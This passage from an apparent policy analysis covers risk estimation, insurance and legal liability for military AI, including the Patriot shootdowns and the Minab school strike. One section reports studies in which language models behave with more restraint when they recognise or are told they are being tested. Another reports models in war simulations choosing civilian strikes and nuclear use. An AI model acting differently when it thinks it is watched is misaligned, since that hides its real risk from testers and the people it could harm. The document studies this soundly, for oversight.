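The figures here are invented. The Army tests its radar-hunting drone on a range in the American desert. The main danger to outsiders is that the drone flies off the range, fails to destroy itself and attacks something.

In 600 flights the drone has never left the range. When nothing has gone wrong in n trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 1 in 200. The self-destruct system has worked in all 300 of its trials, so its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, a cautious estimate of the chance that both happen on one flight is

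1/200 × 1/100 = 1/20,000

The next step is to work out who is exposed. Physical forces determine where rocket debris lands, but this drone steers towards radar transmitters, so people at an airport within its range may be exposed.

| What a stray drone hits | Chance | Average casualties | Chance × casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country or a house | 79.8% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The airport's radar | 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
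| A crowded terminal | 0.2% | 30 | 0.06 |

A stray drone would therefore cause 0.9 casualties on average. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000045 expected casualties per flight, less than half the FAA's collective limit for a launch.

The same figures give an insurance requirement. The chance of hitting the terminal is 1/20,000 × 1/500, or 1 in 10 million, which is the FAA's threshold for third-party losses. Under its formula for maximum probable loss, 30 casualties would require $112.5 million of insurance.

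The weakest assumption is that the two failures are unrelated. If the same jamming could both confuse the drone and block the self-destruct signal, the chance of a stray attack might be as high as 1 in 200. Expected casualties would then be 0.0045 per flight, 45 times the limit. Testers could check for this by jamming both systems at once. The estimate is rough, but a regulator could challenge each figure in it and ask for more tests.

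### Illustration 2: targeting software in a campaign

For the army's targeting software, the expected number of casualties from mistaken strikes is

N × e × a × h

The table gives invented values for two armies that use identical software.

| Term | Careful army | Hasty army | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, buildings the software flags | 500 | 5,000 | The size and pace of the campaign |
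| e, share flagged wrongly | 2% | 15% | The software, the age of the records and the enemy's behaviour |
| a, share of wrong flags that lead to a strike | 10% | 60% | The officers' time, training and other sources |
| h, casualties in each mistaken strike | 1 | 6 | The weapon, the hour and any warning |
| **Expected casualties** | **1** | **2,700** | |

Before delivery, the supplier can measure only e, and only on records like the ones it has. The army's choices largely determine the other terms. A licence could limit how the system is used, for example to at most 1,000 buildings and to records no more than 90 days old, much as a launch licence specifies a flight. Without such conditions, an insurer could not tell whether it was covering one casualty or thousands.

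Errors with a common cause add to the difficulty. If each of 2,000 flags had a separate 5% chance of being wrong, about 100 would be wrong, and the total would rarely be above 120. But software that handles reoccupied houses badly will repeat the mistake wherever families have returned. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the standard deviation of the total is

√[N × e × (1 − e) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)]

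If mistakes are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes per campaign is about 10. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, it rises to about 138, although the average is still 100. Most campaigns would have fewer mistakes than average, and a few would have several hundred. An insurer would have to hold enough money to cover the bad campaigns. Trout and colleagues warn that when one loss can outweigh the rest of an insurer's business, selling more policies adds risk faster than it adds premiums.

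A shared error can also go unnoticed for a long time. A rocket explosion is obvious, but an army may record a strike on a family's house as the destruction of a command post.

### What testing revealed about the Patriot

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. These shootdowns are the best-documented case of an automated weapon performing differently in war from what its users expected. The software classified the British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, otherwise judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

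The same two mistakes give very different failure rates:

| Measured against | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The 11 times American Patriot units engaged a target | 18% |
| The 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft | About 1 in 20,000 |
| The millions of times a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft | About 1 in a million or lower |

The Patriot would have met a limit of one mistake per 10,000 friendly flights, but not a limit of 5% on wrongly chosen targets. A regulator would therefore have to decide which rate to limit. The 18% rate of wrongly chosen targets is also very uncertain, because it comes from only 11 engagements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

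Testing had given some warning. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army study of how people and the system worked together, Hawley (2007) found that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested this. Crews had learned to trust the system, and the crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to decide. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also performed badly, as it had in many training exercises.

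The war also differed from the one the designers had prepared for. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. According to Hawley, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still too frequent when the Army later tested updated software. Poor crew training made the results less reliable.

The earlier tests had identified the kind of mistake that would kill people, but they could not show how often it would happen with real crews and many friendly aircraft in the sky. The Army could have estimated the risk much better by testing the crews and software together under those conditions.

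### How people use the advice

People can trust a machine too little as well as too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification. The share of wrong recommendations that officers act on is therefore hard to predict from the software's accuracy.

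One experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, some of it wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

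The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6% when they were told it was still being tested. The public's rates were almost the same under both descriptions. This suggests that military training can help, but it also means that a licence could change the risk it was supposed to measure, because officers who trusted licensed software more would accept more of its remaining mistakes.

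The experiment cannot give a figure for a real campaign. The cadets were students identifying pictures, and they may have changed fewer answers than the public partly because they were better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public.

### How models behave in simulated wars

In studies of simulated conflicts, the failure rates of large language models vary widely with the model and the situation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* ran 90 crisis simulations with three older models. Between 16.7% and 66.7% of simulations included attacks on civilian objects, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times as many as Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on, so a short test could understate the problem.

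*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of its games without one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have greatly underestimated GPT-5.2's use of these weapons in the games with deadlines.

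A model can give different answers even to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected 380,560 responses from eight models to scenarios written by experts. They asked each question five times and shuffled the options. On questions about escalation, all five answers were the same only 43% of the time. ERNIE chose options to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Seven of the eight models chose those options most often when advising North Korea.

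These studies are good evidence against relying on a single test of a general model, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often targeting software would flag the wrong house, because they used invented crises and models that nobody had adapted for the task. Jensen and colleagues also point out that giving different countries different advice may be strategically appropriate.

### When a model recognises the test

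A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The researchers did not measure whether models would recognise a test without being asked, or behave differently if they did.

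Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, studied whether models answer differently when told they are being tested. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in scenarios that varied the chance of success, public support and three kinds of cost. Half the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence reduced the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 when it was included.

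That sentence was unusually direct, and the models may have responded to it as a hint about the answer the user wanted. It does not show that they were hiding anything. But if models show more restraint when a test is obvious, the error rate from that test could be too low.

Real cases are less artificial than tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

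The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reasonably argues that if real tasks look the same as test tasks, a model should suspect a test equally often in both, so the test results still apply. This is reassuring only if the army tests the software with its real screens, records and instructions. Even then, a model could mistake a real war for an exercise and take less care because it thinks nobody can get hurt. These concerns apply to a general language model that recommends targets, but not to a simple radar receiver in a drone.

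### What insurers do now

Liability insurers have long refused to cover losses from war, and many are now preparing to exclude losses from AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, proposed an updated war exclusion for general liability policies from 1 January 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025).

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO also introduced that month. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for finished products and completed work, which a supplier would probably claim on if its software caused harm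 after delivery.

The exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Software that writes a list of suspected command posts probably fits that definition. It is less clear whether a drone component that only sorts radar signals does, and courts have not yet decided how broadly the definition applies.

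Berkley, an insurer, went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. As of July 2026, it was unclear how many insurers would adopt either kind of exclusion. Some may prefer to keep their customers and charge more.

If a drone strayed during a peacetime test, probably only the AI exclusion in the supplier's insurance would matter, but a mistaken strike in a war might also fall under the war exclusion. A law that required $100 million of cover could therefore require insurance that nobody sells. Launch law avoids this problem by limiting the required cover to what the market can supply, but for wartime AI that might be close to zero.

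The exclusions show that insurers do not want to cover AI by accident in policies they priced for other risks, but AI may still be insurable. The law firm Fenwick compares the exclusions to the early treatment of cyber attacks, which insurers first covered without meaning to, then excluded, and later covered in separate policies. Trout and colleagues add that nuclear insurers were pricing risk accurately by the 1970s with very little accident data. But reactors change slowly, while the length of task that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so past losses may be a poor guide to the risks of the next version.

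### Measurements that would settle it

Mistakes by targeting software may be common enough to count, whereas nobody can watch enough rocket launches to measure a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident. If an army checked a random sample of 500 flagged buildings and found that 5% were wrongly flagged, the true error rate would probably be within two percentage points of that. The army should check the buildings before any attack, because it can be hard to tell afterwards what a destroyed building was used for.

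It would need a separate sample for each setting, such as a city with recent photographs or a village with year-old records. It should also record how often officers act on a wrong recommendation. Those two figures would replace the worst guesses in the campaign illustration.

Suppliers and armed forces could then pool their incident reports, including reports of mistakes that somebody caught in time. American anaesthetists and their insurers did something similar by studying confidential malpractice claims. According to Trout and colleagues, anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to a tenth of that by the 1990s, and many experts regard the project as a major reason. The incident reports in the October Senate bill that Vincent describes would not be enough to calculate a failure rate, because the Pentagon would also need to know how many times troops had used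 the software without a mistake.

Each update would need the same tests again, plus some new cases, with each run several times. Chupilkin recommends comparing obvious tests with less obvious ones. The army could do this by running a new version on live records for a few weeks without showing officers its recommendations.

If the error rate in each setting stayed within a factor of two or three across updates and campaigns, Congress could set a limit and insurers could start to price the risk. If it often jumped fivefold, the rate certified in a licence would already be out of date, a fixed insurance requirement would be little better than a guess, and the government would have to bear most of the risk.

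## Who controls the system, and can the injured make a claim?

A launch company flies its own rocket, so it is clear who was operating it when debris falls on a town. A supplier of targeting software usually hands it to an army, which then chooses the targets, the settings and the pace. Congress can use an error rate to judge how dangerous the software is, but who should pay for a particular mistake depends on who could still have prevented it and on whether the injured have anywhere to take a claim.

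### Who has control when somebody is hurt

Suppliers often stay involved long after delivery. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* notes that Lockheed Martin had served as the Navy's Aegis engineering agent for 40 years. Northrop Grumman installed and maintained automatic guns at American bases to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Companies that test an autonomous weapon often win the contract to upgrade it.

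The arrangements differ in who has control at the moment of harm:

| Arrangement | Who has control | What the supplier could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier tests its own product before delivery | The supplier | Stop the test |
| The supplier's staff help to run the system in the field | The armed forces, partly through the supplier's employees | Supervise its staff |
| The army uses software on the supplier's servers | The army chooses targets, but the supplier can change the model or block a request | Monitor, correct or refuse |
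| The army runs its own installed copy | The army | Nothing until the next update |
| The army activates an autonomous weapon | The army chose the place and time, but nobody chose the particular target | Usually nothing |

Only the first arrangement closely resembles a licensed launch. OpenAI's cloud service falls under the third, and the copies of Claude that the Pentagon has installed fall under the fourth. The last arrangement is the hardest to judge. The supplier no longer controls the system, but its design choices matter more because no officer examined the target.

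One strike can also involve several of these arrangements. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, draws on many data feeds. Government analysts supply much of the intelligence, Anthropic supplied a language model, and officers decide what to attack.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The provincial governor put the time at 10.45 in the morning (cited in Amnesty International, 2026). Airwars (2026), a non-profit that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. In July, 25 U.S. senators wrote to Hegseth that the strike had reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children (U.S. Senate, 2026).

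The physical evidence strongly suggests that the United States struck the school. Just Security, an online law journal, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the munitions were accurate and guided, and that no malfunction had sent them off course. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, so American forces probably aimed at the building because they thought it belonged to the base.

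Explanations of that mistake come from press reports citing unnamed officials. The senators' letter summarises several of these reports. An analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating that database. The system also displayed warnings that the intelligence was old, which users reportedly ignored for "expediency".

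Officials have given different accounts of AI's part in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers who did not compare new satellite pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. In September, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI.

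Both accounts could be true, since software can show an outdated record exactly as entered, and officers can then trust it too much. But neither comes with published evidence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Neither description shows that the software proposed the school.

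Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). His ignorance is plausible, because Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude. Without that information, Anthropic can neither clear its model of fault nor learn from any mistake the model made.

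By June, the Pentagon had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars. AP (2026) found in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately. Investigators reportedly submitted their findings to senior officials in April, but the Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the campaign in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

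A Senate defence bill would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he hands over the unredacted investigation, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to ask for immediate investigations by inspectors general, who audit government departments from within. They asked that the inspectors have unrestricted access and that more of the results be made public.

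The senators' letter concerns two incidents, Minab and a military interdiction that commanders called off after AI had allegedly put false information into an intelligence report. On Minab, the senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data. They also want to know whether other serious failures have gone undisclosed. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

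### Tracing the mistake

An investigator would want to know whether the fault lay in the design, the data, an update or the command. Each would leave different records:

| Possible fault | Records that would show it | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The specification, test results and list of known faults | The supplier and the Pentagon office that bought the system |
| Data | The history of the target's entry, the dates of the pictures and the names of those who checked them | Intelligence agencies and Central Command, which ran the campaign |
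| Update | The version in use, what had changed and how it performed in tests | The supplier and the Pentagon |
| Command | What the screen showed, who dismissed a warning, how long the review took and what orders officers had about speed | Central Command |

The reported failures at Minab fall mainly under data and command. The missing connection between the two databases might also be a design fault, depending on who had agreed to connect them. The families would have an argument against Palantir if it had promised the connection and not built it, but a much weaker one if the Pentagon never asked for it. The contracts might settle this, but Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Hegseth in July that he had given virtually no details of his agreements with eight AI firms.

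Investigators with full access could do more than read logs. They could rebuild the target file as it stood that morning, run it through the same version of the software and see what it recommended. They could then give the file to officers who did not know the case, showing the recommendation to only some of them. If both groups approved the strike equally often, the old record would seem to be a bigger problem than the AI.

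Nobody outside the government can do any of this. The Pentagon's own watchdog examined part of the system shortly before the war, but its evaluation is classified. DoD Inspector General (2026) lists it as an evaluation of how one intelligence agency had integrated Maven, dated 10 February, 18 days before the strike.

### Where a family can turn

The parents of a girl who died at the school would first have to overcome the government's immunity from suit. The combat exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which barred the Iran Air relatives' claims in *Koohi*, would probably bar theirs too. The act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to every injury suffered abroad, even if the careless decision took place in the United States, so the parents could not avoid it by showing that somebody in Florida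 had failed to update a database.

Judges are also reluctant to review the choice of military targets. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the US government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied this and sued, but the D.C. Circuit rejected their case in 2010 because it would have required a court to decide whether the attack was justified.

A suit against Palantir or another supplier would avoid the foreign-country exclusion, which protects only the government. The parents would still face whatever remains of the contractor immunity in *Koohi*, and they would have to prove that the supplier made a mistake that caused the strike. If officers ignored a warning from the software, the supplier would have a good defence. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the logs out of court, and a judge might then dismiss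 the case.

Congress wrote the Foreign Claims Act for foreigners whom American forces injure abroad, but the act excludes harm that results directly or indirectly from American combat. Its exception for some accidents involving military aircraft on their way to or from a mission would not cover a missile that hit the building its crew had aimed at. If a Navy lorry had run over the girl in a friendly port, her parents could have applied within two years. A military commission can award up to $100,000 without a trial, and the law provides a way to pay more.

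This exclusion applies whether or not the victims' country is an enemy. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped find them. According to Airwars, this was the first time the American military had publicly said this about individual strikes. The Iraqi government, an American partner, said the strikes hit civilian sites. Bereaved Iraqis would have faced the same combat exclusion as the parents in Minab.

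The Pentagon can still choose to pay civilians whom American forces have harmed, without admitting liability. A 2019 law let it spend up to $3 million a year on these payments. If it had spent a whole year's money on 175 deaths in Minab, that would have come to about $17,000 per death. No family can demand a payment, and a commander must first judge the recipient friendly to the United States, a condition that a family in Iran might struggle to meet.

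In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon admitted the mistake, published a redacted investigation within seven months and paid about $6,000 for each death. Those payments were small, but they followed an admission of error, which the families in Minab have not had. There may also be fewer officials to arrange payments now. In a letter to Hegseth about an inspector general's report of May 2026, Crow and Warren describe staff losses in the Pentagon's programme for reducing and responding to civilian harm.

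That leaves a claim by Iran, which could argue that planners who relied on years-old intelligence had failed to take feasible precautions. Iran would struggle to find a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Iran's case over the airliner relied partly on a civil aviation treaty, which would not apply to a school. It also invoked a 1955 friendship treaty, but the United States announced in 2018 that it was ending that treaty.

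A state's claim can succeed when the International Court of Justice has jurisdiction. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm during a war two decades earlier, including $225 million for deaths and injuries. If no court had jurisdiction, Iran would have to negotiate, perhaps as part of a peace settlement. The claim would belong to the Iranian government, which could give it up in exchange for something else.

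### What Canada recovered for Cosmos 954

Space law has produced one well-known claim between states. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a small nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive pieces across northern Canada. It hurt nobody, but Canadian and American teams spent months searching for the fragments. A year later Canada asked the Soviet Union for C$6,041,174.70, less than half of what it had spent on the search and clean-up.

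Canada based its claim mainly on the Liability Convention, arguing that radioactive debris had made land unfit for use and that this counted as damage to property. It also relied on the Outer Space Treaty and on general principles of international law, including its sovereignty over its territory. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability.

Liability for damage on the ground is absolute under the convention, so Canada did not need to know whether a designer, a faulty part or a controller in Moscow had caused the crash. Mexico would not need to know the cause either if a private American rocket hit one of its schools. The parents in Minab would need that kind of information for almost any claim, and the Pentagon holds most of it.

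The precedent has limits. Canada got about half of what it asked for, more than three years after the crash, and no tribunal ruled on whether contaminated land was "damage". Mexico's position over the metal on Bagdad Beach is therefore uncertain, particularly since that debris may not be radioactive or otherwise dangerous. The Soviet Union was also paying for a peacetime accident. Governments are less willing to accept liability without fault in war, where they expect to kill people and some of the dead will be bystanders.

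### Is there a gap in responsibility?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Sparrow argued that if such a weapon committed an atrocity, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. The programmers would have warned that the weapon might make mistakes, and they could not have foreseen what it would learn. The commander would not have chosen the target and could not have predicted it. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such a weapon.

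One reply is that the commander knew the weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway. People who take a serious risk with other people's lives can be to blame for the result even if they did not foresee the details. This reply is convincing when the commander knows roughly how large the risk is. It is weaker if the supplier has overstated the weapon's accuracy, though the supplier is then an obvious party to blame.

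Many lawyers think the problem is one of proof. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute accepts that states and individuals remain responsible under existing law, but gives four reasons why this is hard to apply:

- Lawyers still disagree about how some rules apply to autonomous weapons.
- Unpredictable systems make existing disputes about responsibility worse.
- A large number of people help to build and use each system.
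- Investigators may be unable to work out how an opaque model reached its answer.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, likewise thinks the main difficulty is finding out who decided what, and on what information. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 wants new laws. He told Invezz, in *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question*, that human decisions stop being meaningful if commanders do not know where the computer's information came from "or how recent it is".

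Moyes's description fits what officials have reported about Minab, but an old paper map could cause the same problem. Criminal law also had a gap before AI, because an honest mistake is not normally a war crime. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people over the strike on the Kunduz hospital, for which no AI was to blame, but prosecuted none of them.

The argument that military AI creates a new gap in state responsibility is therefore weak. The United States is responsible for an unlawful strike on the school whether the error began in a database, a model or an officer's judgment, and the Pentagon could publish its investigation and pay the families under existing law. Better logs would help the parents prove what happened, but no court would have to hear their claim for compensation and no fund would have to pay it. Creating either obligation would require new legislation or a new agreement between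 states.

Existing law could also apply to more senior commanders than the argument about machines suggests. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor, and former officials said that the people behind the systems may have been unable to keep up. The duty to take feasible precautions applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out, so it could cover the commanders who decided how many targets to hit on the first day and how many analysts would check them.
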